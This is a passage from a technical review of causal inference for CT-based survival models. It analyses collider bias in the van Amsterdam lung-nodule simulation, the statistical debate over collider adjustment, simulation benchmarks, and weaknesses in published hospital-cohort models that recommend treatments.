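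They then generated 3,000 training patients and 1,000 validation patients from the equations below. $N(m, s)$ stands for a random number from a bell-shaped distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$.

| Variable | How the computer generates it |
|---|---|
| Aggressiveness of the tumour, $u_1$ | $N(0,\ 0.7071)$ |
| Fitness of the patient, $u_2$ | $N(0,\ 0.7071)$ |
| Heterogeneity of the tumour, $z$ | $N(0,\ 1)$ |
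| Size of the tumour, $x$ | $N(u_1 - u_2,\ 0.05)$ |
| Treatment, $t$ | 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-v})$, where $v$ is $N(u_2 - 0.5,\ 0.25)$; otherwise 0 |
| Survival, $y$ | $N(t - z - 2u_1 - 0.5,\ 0.05)$ |

The story behind the equations is that aggressive tumours grow larger and shorten life, while fit patients have stronger immune systems, which keep their tumours smaller. Doctors judge fitness by eye and more often give fit patients the more intensive treatment ($t = 1$). The data include neither fitness nor aggressiveness. Treatment adds exactly 1 to every patient's survival, which is an abstract score that can be negative, and there is no censoring. (The paper puts the share of treated patients at about 50%, but the printed equation gives about 39%. This does not affect the argument.)

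The simulation assigned each generated patient the real slice whose measured size and heterogeneity were closest to $x$ and $z$. The network's input images therefore showed real nodules whose appearance carried information about the generated survival.

### Why adjusting for size hides part of the benefit

In these equations, fitness affects survival only through treatment. Treated and untreated patients therefore have equally aggressive tumours on average, so comparing the two groups directly gives an unbiased estimate of the treatment effect. Adjusting for tumour size biases that estimate, because tumour size is a collider, affected by both fitness and aggressiveness.

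Tumour size is aggressiveness minus fitness, so patients whose tumour size is 0, the average, must be as fit as their tumours are aggressive. A fit patient with an average-sized tumour must have an aggressive one, because the immune system would have kept a less aggressive tumour smaller. The table shows 100 fit and 100 frail patients with tumours of this size and average heterogeneity.

| | Fitness | Aggressiveness | Number treated | Survival if treated | Survival if untreated |
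|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 fit patients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 100 frail patients | −0.5 | −0.5 | 27 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Treatment adds 1 to survival in both rows. But the 77 treated patients have an average survival of 0.20 and the 123 untreated patients −0.31, so treatment appears to add only 0.51. Most of the treated patients are fit, and at this size the fit patients have the worse tumours. The same happens at every other size, so an analysis that adjusted perfectly for size would find about half of the true effect.

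On the causal diagram, the path is treatment ← fitness → size ← aggressiveness → survival. Because size is a collider, this path creates no association between treatment and survival until an analysis holds size fixed. Treatment then becomes associated with survival through fitness and aggressiveness, as well as through its real effect. (One sentence of the paper swaps the labels of fitness and aggressiveness, but the equations put fitness on the treatment side.)

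An ordinary network makes this mistake even when tumour size is not an input variable. Patients with larger tumours die sooner, so measuring size from the image improves the network's predictions during training.

### Removing size from the network

Van Amsterdam and colleagues' correction requires researchers to know that size is a collider and to be able to measure it. Training then minimises the sum of three terms:

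$$L = L_y + L_x + L_{\text{reg}}$$

$L_y$ is the usual term, the mean squared error of the predicted survival. $L_x$ is the mean squared difference between the measured size and the first of the network's six features, so it trains that feature to represent size. $L_{\text{reg}}$ penalises the other five features if they still contain information about size. At each training step, a linear regression predicts size from these five features, and the penalty is the amount by which it does better than guessing the average:

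$$L_{\text{reg}} = \max\left(0,\ \text{MSE}(\bar{x}, x') - \text{MSE}(\hat{x}^{\text{reg}}, x')\right)$$

Here $x'$ is the measured size, $\bar{x}$ is its average, $\hat{x}^{\text{reg}}$ is the regression's prediction and MSE is the mean squared error. After training, the researchers froze the network, discarded the size feature, and regressed survival on treatment and the five remaining features. The weight on treatment is the estimated effect.

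They compared the corrected network with an ordinary one and with three regressions that used the generated numbers instead of images. For a fair comparison, they added noise to the size and heterogeneity values in the regressions to match a network's error in estimating them from a CT slice.

| Model | Information used | Mean squared error | Estimated effect (truth: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | treatment | 2.74 | 1.02 |
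| Regression | treatment, heterogeneity | 1.99 | 1.00 |
| Regression | treatment, heterogeneity, size | 1.39 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary network | treatment, whole image | 1.83 | 0.66 |
| Corrected network | treatment, image without size | 2.23 | 1.02 |

The ordinary network's prediction error was 18% lower than the corrected network's, but it underestimated the treatment effect by a third. With 3,000 patients, chance typically shifts such an estimate by only about 0.05. Teams normally choose the network that predicts more accurately on validation patients, which here would have meant choosing the biased one. Validation could not reveal the bias because the same equations had assigned treatments to both the training and validation patients.

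The regressions show that the bias comes from adjusting for size. Adding heterogeneity reduces the error from 2.74 to 1.99 and leaves the estimated effect correct, because heterogeneity is unrelated to who gets treated. Adding size reduces the error further but also lowers the estimated effect to 0.65, almost exactly the ordinary network's estimate. The corrected network could at best have matched the regression without size, which had an error of 1.99. Its error was 2.23, still well below the 2.74 for treatment alone, so the image did improve the predictions.

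The researchers also tested what happens when the size measurement is on the wrong scale. In one test, survival depended on the nodule's diameter, but the network received its volume, which grows with the cube of the diameter. In the other, survival depended on volume and the network received diameter. The corrected network estimated effects of 0.99 and 1.02, and its error barely changed. This is reassuring about the choice of scale, but a wrong scale still ranks the nodules correctly by size, so it is a milder fault than an outline that misses half the tumour.

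The bias grows when fitness matters more to doctors, as an earlier version of the study shows. *Controlling for Biasing Signals in Images for Prognostic Models* (van Amsterdam and Eijkemans, 2019) gave fitness 1.8 times as much weight in the choice of treatment. The ordinary network estimated an effect of only 0.41, and the corrected one estimated 0.99. The ordinary network again had the lower error, 1.72 against 2.00.

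### How much depends on the equations

Van Amsterdam and colleagues write that their simulation does not accurately reflect the real world and that they chose the simplest diagram that produces the problem. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* also calls the causal structure the simplest possible, and asks for more realistic versions in which treatment is confounded or something in the image changes the treatment's effect. A plain-language account of the study, *Using deep learning to make better treatment decisions*, leaves open how well the method would work with more complex equations.

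The result is sensitive to small changes in the equations. Fitness would normally help patients live longer whatever their treatment, but in the simulation it does not. Tumour size normally influences the choice of treatment, but the simulated doctors ignore it. The next table shows what the published equations imply if either assumption is changed. In the second row, each unit of fitness adds 1 to survival. In the third, doctors give tumour size half the weight they give fitness, and give the intensive treatment less often to patients with larger tumours.

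| Equations | Estimate ignoring size | Estimate adjusting perfectly for size |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Fitness also lengthens survival directly | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Doctors also avoid treating larger tumours | 1.4 | 0.5 |

The true effect is 1 in every row. When fitness affects survival directly, it is a confounder, and removing size from the network makes the estimate worse than leaving it in. In the third row, size is both a collider and a confounder, so removing it and leaving it in produce similar errors in opposite directions. Recording fitness would remove the bias in all three rows, because an analysis could then adjust for both size and fitness.

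The third row is probably closest to practice. *CausalDeepCENT* (Jeong and Jia, 2022) includes a diagram for breast cancer in which tumour size is a possible collider, because age and the activity of certain genes affect it. In the diagram, size also influences whether a patient gets chemotherapy and how long she lives, so a network that discarded size would leave out a confounder.

According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, the correction can handle several colliders by reserving one feature for each. But each collider has to be known and measured. An overly simple diagram can cause bias, according to the scoping review, for instance if the image also contains a second collider that nobody measured.

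### The dispute over adjusting for colliders

Statisticians debated whether to adjust for pre-treatment colliders before the question arose for CT networks. Donald Rubin and Paul Rosenbaum advised researchers to adjust for everything measured before treatment. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal diagrams, objected that some of these variables could be colliders. One example in the debate was a study of smoking and lung cancer that adjusts for seat-belt use. Wearing a seat belt may reflect both a person's attitude to social norms, which affects smoking, and their attitude to health, which affects cancer risk. If the two attitudes are unrelated, adjusting for seat-belt use links smoking to cancer even if smoking doesn't cause cancer.

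Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, calculated how large this bias is. They assumed straight-line relationships and put all variables on a common scale, so that the strength of each arrow lies between −1 and 1. In terms of the lung example, let $a$ be the strength of fitness → treatment, $b$ of fitness → size, $c$ of aggressiveness → size, and $d$ of aggressiveness → survival. Adjusting for size then causes a bias of

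$$-\frac{abcd}{1-(ab)^2}$$

The product of four fractions is usually tiny. If all four arrows have a strength of 0.3, the bias is −0.008. The bias becomes large only when the arrows are very strong and the two causes almost completely determine the collider.

The 2019 simulation is an extreme case, because fitness and aggressiveness explain more than 99% of the variation in tumour size. A real tumour's size also depends on other things, such as how early it was found. If fitness and aggressiveness explained only half the variation, the same equations would give an estimated effect of about 0.8 after perfect adjustment for size. If they explained a fifth, it would be about 0.9. The study proves that a more accurate network can be more misleading, but the bias it found is close to a worst case for this diagram.

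Ding and Miratrix also analysed a collider that is itself a confounder, which they call a butterfly structure. When every arrow has a strength of 0.2, the bias is 0.056 without adjustment and −0.0017 with it. Confounding passes through only two arrows, so it contributes 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, while the collider's bias is smaller because it is the product of four arrow strengths. They concluded that adjusting for all pre-treatment variables is reasonable except in extreme cases. They also doubted that the two attitudes in the seat-belt example are unrelated, since income and family background probably affect both.

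In *Comment on Ding and Miratrix*, Pearl (2015) accepted their formulas but not their conclusion. For a collider whose two causes are correlated, he compared the bias that adjustment adds with the confounding it is meant to remove. The added bias is 21–33% of the confounding when the arrow strengths and correlation are between 0.2 and 0.3, and 94–137% when they are between 0.6 and 0.7. Ding and Miratrix had also concentrated on positive relationships, where the two biases partly cancel. The biases reinforce each other when an odd number of the relevant relationships are negative. Pearl therefore wanted researchers to decide case by case whether to adjust.

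Thoemmes (2015) tested both claims in *M-bias, Butterfly Bias, and Butterfly Bias with Correlated Causes* by trying millions of combinations of positive and negative arrow strengths. The table shows how often adjustment changed the bias by at least 0.05.

| Role of the variable | Adjusting clearly helps | Little difference | Adjusting clearly hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collider whose causes are correlated | 6% | 81% | 13% |
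| Collider and confounder | 62.5% | 32.5% | 5% |
| Collider and confounder, with correlated causes | 50% | 41% | 9% |

Adjustment thus usually helps when the variable is also a confounder, but the exceptions can be severe. In the last row, adjustment reduced the bias by 0.23 on average where it clearly helped, but added 2.42 on average where it clearly hurt. Thoemmes concluded that researchers should still draw the diagram, since they can't otherwise know whether they have one of the harmful cases. In a study of chronic pain and depression, he and his colleagues spent many hours on a diagram and ended up adjusting for every pre-treatment variable anyway.

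These percentages count combinations on a grid, where very strong arrows are as common as weak ones, so they are not the chances that a real study goes wrong. They still offer some guidance for CT models. Researchers should normally keep tumour size, because it influences treatment and has many causes. Removing it would require strong evidence that doctors ignore it, and an unrecorded confounder such as fitness is the bigger danger.

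### Confounders that the image shows only partly

Simulation studies of CT survival models should therefore vary how much of the confounding a network can detect in the scan. Two recent studies tested the case where the image contains all of it. Both used a public collection of almost 6,000 chest X-rays of children, some with pneumonia.

In *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations*, Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler (2025) generated treatments and outcomes so that children with pneumonia were treated more often and had worse outcomes. Comparing treated with untreated children therefore made the treatment look much worse than it was. The researchers then adjusted the comparison using 1,024 features of each X-ray, extracted by a network that others had trained on large X-ray collections. They used double machine learning, which combines a model of the outcome with a model of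 who gets treated. This removed the bias when both models were plain linear regressions.

It failed with two popular alternatives, the lasso and random forests. The lasso assumes that only a few features matter, and random forests split the data on one feature at a time. But training could just as easily spread information about pneumonia over hundreds of the network's features as concentrate it in a few, so a method that searches for the important ones may miss much of the confounding.

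Prior training also affected the bias. When Schulte and colleagues trained networks from scratch on 500 of the X-rays, the estimate remained biased, even though the images contained all the information needed to correct it. Many hospital CT datasets are about this size. Simulations should use a realistic number of patients, because a method that works with 50,000 scans may fail with 500.

In *Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding*, Jung (2026) calculated a hidden severity score from each X-ray. The score affected both treatment and outcome, and the true effect was again 1. Jung divided each image into four lung regions and a central strip, and added to the strip a mark that depended on both severity and treatment. The mark was therefore a collider, much like a change on a scan taken after treatment has begun.

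A network that adjusted for the whole image missed the true effect by 0.27 on average over 50 generated datasets. As Jung increased the influence of treatment on the mark from zero to its highest setting, the average error grew from 0.10 to 0.57. Jung's own method hides one region at a time, learns a summary of the rest that should make treated and untreated patients comparable, and tests whether the hidden region still differs between the groups. It correctly excluded the marked strip in all 50 datasets, and its average error was 0.14. The method can't help if treatment leaves traces in every region, as chemotherapy might by causing muscle loss throughout the body.

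Hospital scans, as in the muscle-wasting example, are likely to fall between these designs and the one with no visible confounder. A simulation with real CT scans could vary the share of patients whose fitness the scan shows correctly, from 50%, where the scan gives no information about fitness, to 100%. Researchers could then see how much of the confounding their network must detect before its treatment recommendations become correct.

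### Image features that change the effect

The 2019 network has one weight for treatment, so it estimates the same effect for every patient. The main reason to use a scan for choosing treatment is that some tumours respond better than others, and this network cannot learn those differences. Changing the treatment effect in the survival equation from 1 to $1 + z$, where $z$ is tumour heterogeneity, would test this limitation. Patients with more heterogeneous tumours would then benefit more. The average effect would still be 1, but treatment would harm the 16% of patients whose heterogeneity is below −1. A network with a single weight could estimate the average perfectly and still recommend treatment to every patient, including those it would harm.

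Simulations without images already include such variation. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) generates datasets in which each variable has a known role. One version has three variables that confound the comparison, three that change the treatment's effect, two that affect only treatment, two that affect only the outcome, and one that affects nothing. Researchers can then see which kind of variable a method mistakes for another. A CT version could assign these roles to measurable features such as tumour size, muscle area and emphysema.

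*Annotation-Assisted Learning of Treatment Policies From Multimodal Electronic Health Records* (2025) combines real intensive care notes and measurements with a generated treatment and outcome. Age, sex and four heart and circulation diagnoses determine who gets treated and how much each patient benefits. The equations are designed so that a patient's risk without treatment is not enough to identify who benefits most. CT simulations need the same feature, because if benefit always rose with risk, an ordinary prognosis model would appear good at choosing treatments.

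The treatment effect can also change over time, as it probably does for surgery, so the treatment that is better at six months could be worse at five years. *Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Deep Survival Learners* (Ghosal, Meng and colleagues, 2026) develops a network that estimates a separate effect for each point in time and applies it to lung cancer data. A simulation with a constant hazard ratio would give no reason to prefer such a method.

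### Censoring and rarely used treatments

The lung-nodule and X-ray simulations have no censoring, although it is common in most CT survival datasets. The most thorough test of censoring, *SurvHTE-Bench* (Noroozizadeh, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), uses tables of numbers instead of images. It compared 53 methods for estimating how a treatment's effect on survival differs between patients. Its 40 generated datasets pair each of five survival patterns with each of eight setups for treatment assignment and censoring. Some datasets imitate randomised trials. Others include a hidden confounder, patients who are certain to get one of the treatments, or patients who leave the study for reasons related to their survival.

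The outcome was restricted mean survival time, which averages survival time up to a chosen limit. With a limit of five years, a patient who lives three years counts as three and one who lives nine counts as five. This avoids guessing how long the longest survivors will live.

No method was best everywhere. A DeepSurv network with treatment as one of its inputs had the best average rank, 5.17 out of 53. The recommender rule in the previous section uses the same design. This rank does not establish that the rule is safe, because it only compares the methods with each other, and a hidden confounder could bias all of them.

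Even without confounding, methods that train a separate survival model for each treatment fell to the bottom of the ranking in the simulated trials where only 5% of patients got the treatment. Of 5,000 training patients, only about 250 were treated. A CT network would probably need more treated patients than that, because it also has to learn features from the scans.

Heavy censoring harmed the estimates most. In one pattern with more than 70% of patients censored, almost all methods got the average effect wrong, even in the simulated randomised trials. In the lung cancer data of Wang and colleagues, described earlier, 57% of patients were censored, which is in the benchmark's middle range. Estimates were also worse and less stable when patients left for reasons related to their survival.

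Noroozizadeh and colleagues also showed how to test a method's sensitivity to censoring when the true effect is unknown. They took an HIV trial in which 14% of the 2,139 patients were censored, and artificially censored more until over 90% were. A reliable method should give roughly the same estimate for each patient before and after. One type of random forest designed for survival data came close, but the estimates of several methods based on survival models, including DeepSurv, changed a great deal. Researchers could run the same test on any CT dataset with long follow-up.

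The benchmark is less informative about scans because each generated patient has only five variables and each problem, such as hidden confounding, is either present or absent. The researchers suggest varying the strength of hidden confounding to find the point at which each method fails.

*CaMeWM* (2026), a model that predicts how liver tumours will develop under different treatments, includes a similar list of tests for its underlying theory. One test makes a treatment gradually rarer for some patients and counts how many have between a 5% and a 95% chance of getting it. Another adds a hidden confounder. But the tests use only clinical variables and do not evaluate the imaging network.

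*Uncertainty Quantification for Topological Treatment Effects* (2026) uses about 2,500 real chest CT slices from people with and without covid-19. However, the image is the outcome, and the computer assigns treatment without regard to it. Because the image can't be a confounder, the test doesn't show whether a network can adjust for confounders visible in a scan. None of these benchmarks combines real CT scans taken before treatment with confounded treatment choices and censored survival.

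### What a simulation should measure

Most simulations report the error in the average treatment effect, and some also report the error for individual patients. *SurvHTE-Bench* reports both, using the root mean square error for individuals, a typical error size that gives extra weight to large errors. Neither error shows how many patients would get the worse treatment if doctors followed the model, or how much survival those patients would lose.

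Three versions of the lung-nodule simulation show the difference, starting with the published one. In the second, treatment adds only 0.2 for everyone, which under these equations leaves the ordinary network's bias unchanged. In the third, treatment adds $1 + z$, but a model estimates 1 for everyone. In all three, doctors treat whenever the estimated effect is above zero.

| True effect | Estimated effect | Error in the average | Individual error | Patients given the worse treatment | Average survival lost |
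|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.14 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 100% | 0.20 |
| $1 + z$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 16% | 0.08 |

The first two models are equally biased, but only one of them causes harm, by recommending the worse treatment for every patient. The third model estimates the average effect correctly but still gives the wrong advice to about one patient in six. In the published simulation, the ordinary network would still have recommended the right treatment despite its bias. The bias would matter if the two treatments were close in effect, or if side effects outweighed a benefit of 0.66 but not a benefit of 1.

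Survival lost is the gap between the policy value of the model's advice and that of the best possible policy. A simulation should also report the policy value of the doctors' original choices. In the invented hospital, the model's advice lost 5 percentage points of five-year survival, while the doctors' original choices lost only 2.5.

Researchers should report the usual accuracy figures next to these measures. Jeong and Jia tested their survival network on generated data that included a collider, and judged it by squared error and the C-index. In the 2019 simulation, the wrong network had the lower squared error. With both kinds of measure in one table, readers can see whether the most accurate model also gave the best treatment advice.

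## Hospital cohorts: CT models offered as guides to treatment

Several teams have offered CT models built from hospital records as guides to treatment, although those records cannot show whether another treatment would have been better for the patient.

### Predicting survival

For *Deep learning for lung cancer prognostication*, Hosny, Parmar and colleagues (2018) collected CT data on 1,194 people with lung cancer from five institutions. Their network used a 50 mm cube of the scan around the tumour to predict whether the patient would be alive two years after starting treatment. They trained it on 317 patients who had radiotherapy at Harvard hospitals and tested it on 307 from a Dutch clinic. For surgery, they retrained only the last layer on 200 patients and tested it on 101 others.

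They measured accuracy by the *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died within two years than to one who did not. The network scored 0.70 for radiotherapy and 0.71 for surgery, where guessing would score 0.5.

Median survival was 3.1 years in the surgical group and 1.3 years in the radiotherapy group. The surgical patients had consistently smaller tumours, so this gap doesn't measure the benefit of surgery. Hosny and colleagues claimed only that the network could sort patients by risk of death, and they asked for tests on new patients.

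Reported accuracy has not risen much since. Chidrawar, Toor and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Prognostic Modelling and Adaptive Treatment Monitoring in Radiation Oncology*, put the C-index of automated CT markers at about 0.6 to 0.7. Lei, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Medical imaging-derived artificial intelligence for prognostic stratification and treatment response prediction*, describe a liver cancer model that uses the whole liver, so nobody has to outline the tumour. It reached 0.750 on scans from outside the group that built it.

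Some much higher figures come from small groups of patients. *A novel multimodal model integrating CT-based deep learning and clinical information* reports an AUC of 0.902 for one-year survival in advanced small cell lung cancer. The CT network alone scored 0.813, and adding a blood marker and whether the cancer had spread to the bones raised the AUC to 0.902. The training group had 99 patients, of whom 22 died within a year. The validation group, from another branch of the same hospital, had 25 patients, of whom 7 died within a year.

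The paper calls this model a reliable tool for clinical decisions and expresses hope that it will identify patients who respond to immunotherapy. But every patient had chemotherapy with immunotherapy, so the data don't show how anyone would have fared on chemotherapy alone. The study also included only patients who had at least two courses of treatment, and a doctor planning the first course cannot know who will have a second.

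Later chest radiotherapy was also more common among patients who survived the year (26 of 77) than among those who died (1 of 22). It may have helped the survivors, or they may have received it because they lived long enough and stayed well enough to have it. Either way, the model predicts survival under this hospital's treatment practices.

### A separate model for each treatment

The simplest way to turn a prognosis into treatment advice is to train one model on each treatment group and apply both models to every patient. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020) did this for people with small, early liver cancers in *Deep Learning Radiomics Based on Contrast-Enhanced Ultrasound Might Optimize Curative Treatments*. Of their 419 patients, 214 had radiofrequency ablation, which destroys the tumour with heat from a needle, and 205 had surgery. All had an ultrasound scan in the week before treatment.

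One model predicted how long patients would live without their cancer progressing after ablation (C-index 0.726), and the other predicted this after surgery (0.741). Liu and colleagues combined each model with clinical data to estimate every patient's chance of surviving two years without progression under each treatment. They concluded that 17.3% of the ablation patients and 27.3% of the surgical patients should have had the other treatment, and that switching would have raised those patients' chances by an average of 12% and 15%, respectively.

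The advice is valid if ablation and surgery patients with the same scan and clinical data would have fared equally well under the same treatment (exchangeability). The C-indexes are not a test of this assumption, because each one measures how well predictions match outcomes only in patients who had the treatment in question.

Prediction error can also create apparent gains. Suppose doctors had chosen perfectly, so that every patient's chance of a good outcome was 10 percentage points higher with the treatment received than with the other one. Suppose also that each model's predictions had random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that the two models' errors were unrelated. The other treatment would then look better for 24% of patients. Their predicted gain from switching would average 8 points, but switching would actually lower their chance of a good outcome by 10 points.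 These invented figures are not far from the published ones, so a result like that of Liu and colleagues does not by itself show that anyone would gain from switching.

Wei, Xiao and colleagues (2026) applied the same design to CT in *Survival Prediction and Treatment Decisions in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*. Of the 409 people with liver cancer they studied, 278 had part of the liver removed and 131 had chemoembolisation, in which doctors deliver chemotherapy through the liver's artery and block the tumour's blood supply. The C-index was 0.861 in 70 surgical test patients and 0.834 in 53 chemoembolisation patients. Wei and colleagues turned each model into a scoring chart and proposed that doctors use the difference between a patient's two scores to help choose a treatment.

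The two groups were very different before treatment:

| | Surgery | Chemoembolisation |
|---|---|---|
| Best grade of liver function | 51% | 24% |
| Early-stage cancer | 51% | 25% |
| Tumour in both halves of the liver | 5% | 34% |
| Median number of tumours | 1 | 2 |
| Alive at last follow-up | 52% | 18% |

The typical tumour in the chemoembolisation group was also nearly twice as wide. The surgical data therefore contain few patients like those who usually had chemoembolisation, so the surgery model has to extrapolate to make predictions for them. Wei and colleagues write that estimating the causal effect requires comparing outcomes within the same patient population.

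Their image network may also have learned from misleading labels. It was trained to separate patients who survived more than three years, labelled low risk, from those with shorter survival times, labelled high risk. Only about a quarter of the 278 surgical patients had a recorded survival time above three years, but 144 were alive when last seen. If the team applied this rule to everyone, they labelled at least 70 of those 144 patients high risk because follow-up had ended too early, which is the censoring problem that survival models are meant to avoid.

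A larger study compared two treatments given through the liver's artery, chemoembolisation and infusion, the latter of which delivers chemotherapy without deliberately blocking the blood supply. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *A deep learning model for personalized intra-arterial therapy planning*, used CT scans and clinical data from 1,725 patients at 12 hospitals. They trained one network for each treatment alone and one for each treatment combined with drugs that act on the whole body. At the nine hospitals that supplied no training data, the AUCs ranged from 0.736 to 0.805 for tumour response or one-year survival.

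The rule for turning these scores into advice compares a patient's score from each network with the median score of that network's training patients. This ranks the patient within each treatment group, but the groups may have different prognoses. For example, a patient might have a predicted survival of 60% with treatment A, where the median is 50%, and 65% with treatment B, where the median is 70%. She would count as low risk under A and high risk under B, even though her predicted survival is better with B.

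Lin and colleagues also write that doctors choose between these treatments mainly on the basis of the patient's physical condition and the tumour's blood supply. Physical condition is the confounder in the fit-and-frail example. The study enrolled only people who could at least do light work, which narrows the range of fitness, but doctors could still have preferred one treatment for the stronger patients.

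It also excluded people who had both treatments during their illness. Doctors may switch when the first treatment fails, so the exclusion could remove some of the worst outcomes. A doctor choosing a first treatment can't know who will later switch.

### Comparing patients who did and did not get the recommended treatment

Lin and colleagues support their advice by reporting that patients responded better or lived longer when the doctors' choice of treatment matched the model's recommendation. Lei and colleagues repeat this finding in their 2026 review without criticising it.

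An, Li and colleagues (2025) offer similar evidence in *Refining Intra-Arterial Therapy Selection for Large Hepatocellular Carcinoma*. They studied 900 patients with large liver tumours who had one of the same two artery treatments. Their model combines a neural network with an analysis of how patients' characteristics interact with treatment. It predicted cancer progression with AUCs of 0.756, 0.664 and 0.701 in internal and external tests. It then sorted patients into a "Maintain" group, whose median survival was 11.3 months, and an "Alter" group, whose median survival was 8.1 months. An, Li and colleagues concluded that the model was a reliable tool for selecting the most suitable treatment.

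Such a difference can appear even when the advice is worthless. In another hypothetical hospital, with 500 fit and 500 frail patients, surgery and radiotherapy work equally well for everyone. Five-year survival is 80% for fit patients and 40% for frail ones under either treatment. A model recommends surgery for the fit and radiotherapy for the frail. The surgeons prefer to operate, so 95% of the fit patients and 40% of the frail ones have surgery.

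| | Recommendation | Received it | Alive at five years | Did not receive it | Alive at five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | surgery | 475 | 380 (80%) | 25 | 20 (80%) |
| Frail | radiotherapy | 300 | 120 (40%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| All | | 775 | 500 (65%) | 225 | 100 (44%) |

Survival was 20 points higher among patients who got the recommended treatment, although the choice of treatment made no difference to anyone's survival. The gap arose because fit patients made up 61% of those who got the recommended treatment and 11% of those who did not. Even if the recommended treatment had lowered everyone's survival by 5 points, survival would still have been 15 points higher among the patients who got it.

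The comparison would be fair if getting the recommended treatment had nothing to do with a patient's outlook. A randomised trial can ensure this, but hospital records cannot, because doctors have reasons for departing from standard advice. They may avoid operating on a patient with weak lungs, or choose a milder drug for someone who seems unlikely to tolerate a stronger one.

An and colleagues' two groups may also differ because a model is more likely to recommend keeping the current treatment when it predicts that the patient will do well on it. The "Maintain" group may therefore contain many patients who would have done well on either treatment.

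Published results from a larger study show this kind of bias. *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Model* (She, Jin and colleagues, 2020) used cancer registry records, without scans, from 17,322 people with lung cancer. The team trained one DeepSurv-type network on 10,766 operations that removed a whole lobe of the lung and another on 1,444 that removed a smaller piece, then recommended whichever operation had the lower predicted risk.

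In the American test data, patients whose operation differed from the recommendation died of lung cancer at 2.99 times the rate of the others. In a Chinese hospital's data, the ratio was 2.14. She and colleagues presented this as evidence of "significant prognostic benefits of following the treatment recommendation". They also compared the two operations separately among patients who got the same recommendation:

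| Recommended operation | Hazard ratio for having the other operation, American data | Hazard ratio, Chinese data |
|---|---|---|
| Whole lobe | 1.79 | 1.92 |
| Smaller piece | 1.54 | 1.33 |
| Both groups together | 2.99 | 2.14 |

(The second row inverts the published ratios of 0.65 and 0.75 so that all the figures point the same way.)

If having the other operation multiplies the death rate by 1.79 in one group and 1.54 in the other, its effect should not reach 2.99 when the groups are combined. The likely explanation is that patients who had the other operation were already at higher risk. The gap is smaller in the Chinese data but in the same direction.

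The separate comparisons are more informative than the combined one, but they don't fully account for patients' fitness. Surgeons often remove a smaller piece because a patient's lungs or heart could not cope with losing a whole lobe, and the registry variables don't include lung function or other illnesses. Some of the apparent benefit of lobe removal in the first row could therefore arise because those patients were fitter. In the second row, the advantage of the smaller operation could be due to chance in both datasets. She and colleagues thus had no clear evidence that their model could identify patients who would do better with less surgery, which a doctor who normally removes the whole lobe would need it to do.

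The registry variables also include the number of lymph nodes that pathologists examined and the number that contained cancer. Both numbers are known only after the operation and partly depend on it, because surgeons usually take out fewer nodes when they remove less lung. A model that uses them adjusts for a consequence of treatment and can't give the same advice before surgery.

### Treatment effects within groups defined by the scan

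Another design uses the scan to sort patients into groups and estimates the effect of treatment within each group. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied this design to stomach cancer in *Biology-guided deep learning predicts prognosis and cancer immunotherapy response*. Their data came from 2,799 patients at four centres in China and the United States, most of whom had surgery with or without chemotherapy afterwards.

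The researchers divided tumours into four classes by staining tissue samples for immune cells and for the connective tissue around the cancer. They then trained a network to predict both the class and the patient's survival without relapse from a CT scan taken before surgery. In two validation groups, it identified the class correctly in 83% and 84% of patients. Its survival score predicted outcomes about as well as the stage that pathologists assign after surgery. Combining the score with clinical factors raised the AUC from 0.73 to 0.77.

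To study chemotherapy, Jiang and colleagues took patients with stage II or III cancer and used *propensity score matching* within each predicted class. This method estimates each patient's probability of getting chemotherapy from recorded characteristics, then pairs treated and untreated patients with similar probabilities. They compared the rate of relapse or death between the matched groups.

| Predicted class | Matched patients | Hazard ratio for chemotherapy | 95% confidence interval |
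|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 274 | 0.258 | 0.172–0.388 |
| 2 | 382 | 0.691 | 0.552–0.914 |
| 3 | 456 | 0.831 | 0.656–1.053 |
| 4 | 520 | 1.669 | 1.363–2.043 |

If the estimates are taken at face value, chemotherapy cuts the rate of relapse or death by about three-quarters in class 1 and raises it by two-thirds in class 4. Jiang and colleagues wrote that they had validated the model for predicting the benefit of chemotherapy. Their analysis is stronger evidence than a comparison of patients who did and did not get the recommended treatment, because it compares treated and untreated patients who have the same predicted class and similar recorded characteristics.

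The estimates are valid if the matched patients in each class would have fared alike without chemotherapy. The team found that most recorded characteristics were similar after matching, but unrecorded ones could still differ, such as how well a patient recovered from surgery. Patients who recover badly may miss chemotherapy and also die sooner, which makes chemotherapy look better than it is. Doctors may also give chemotherapy to patients whose cancer worries them for reasons missing from the records, which makes it look worse.

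Hidden differences of the same size in every class would not explain the contrast between the classes. If they made chemotherapy look 1.7 times worse in each class, the true hazard ratios would be 0.15, 0.41, 0.49 and 0.98. Class 1 would still benefit much more than class 4, but chemotherapy would no longer be harmful in class 4, and class 3 would benefit substantially. The evidence that classes respond differently is therefore stronger than the evidence that any one class should go without chemotherapy. Hidden differences could explain the contrast only if they varied between classes, which is possible because doctors may have different reasons for withholding chemotherapy from patients with different kinds of tumour.

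### Calculating a radiation dose from a risk score

Models can also recommend how much of a treatment to give. *Under the hood* (Gianoli, De Bernardi and Parodi, 2024) describes a system that Lou and colleagues proposed in 2019 for lung tumours treated with stereotactic radiotherapy. A network called Deep Profiler turns the CT scan and an outline of the tumour into a score for the risk that the treated tumour will grow back. A regression called iGray combines this score with the type of lung cancer and the radiation dose to predict the risk of failure within 24 months, then finds the dose at which this predicted risk is below 5%.

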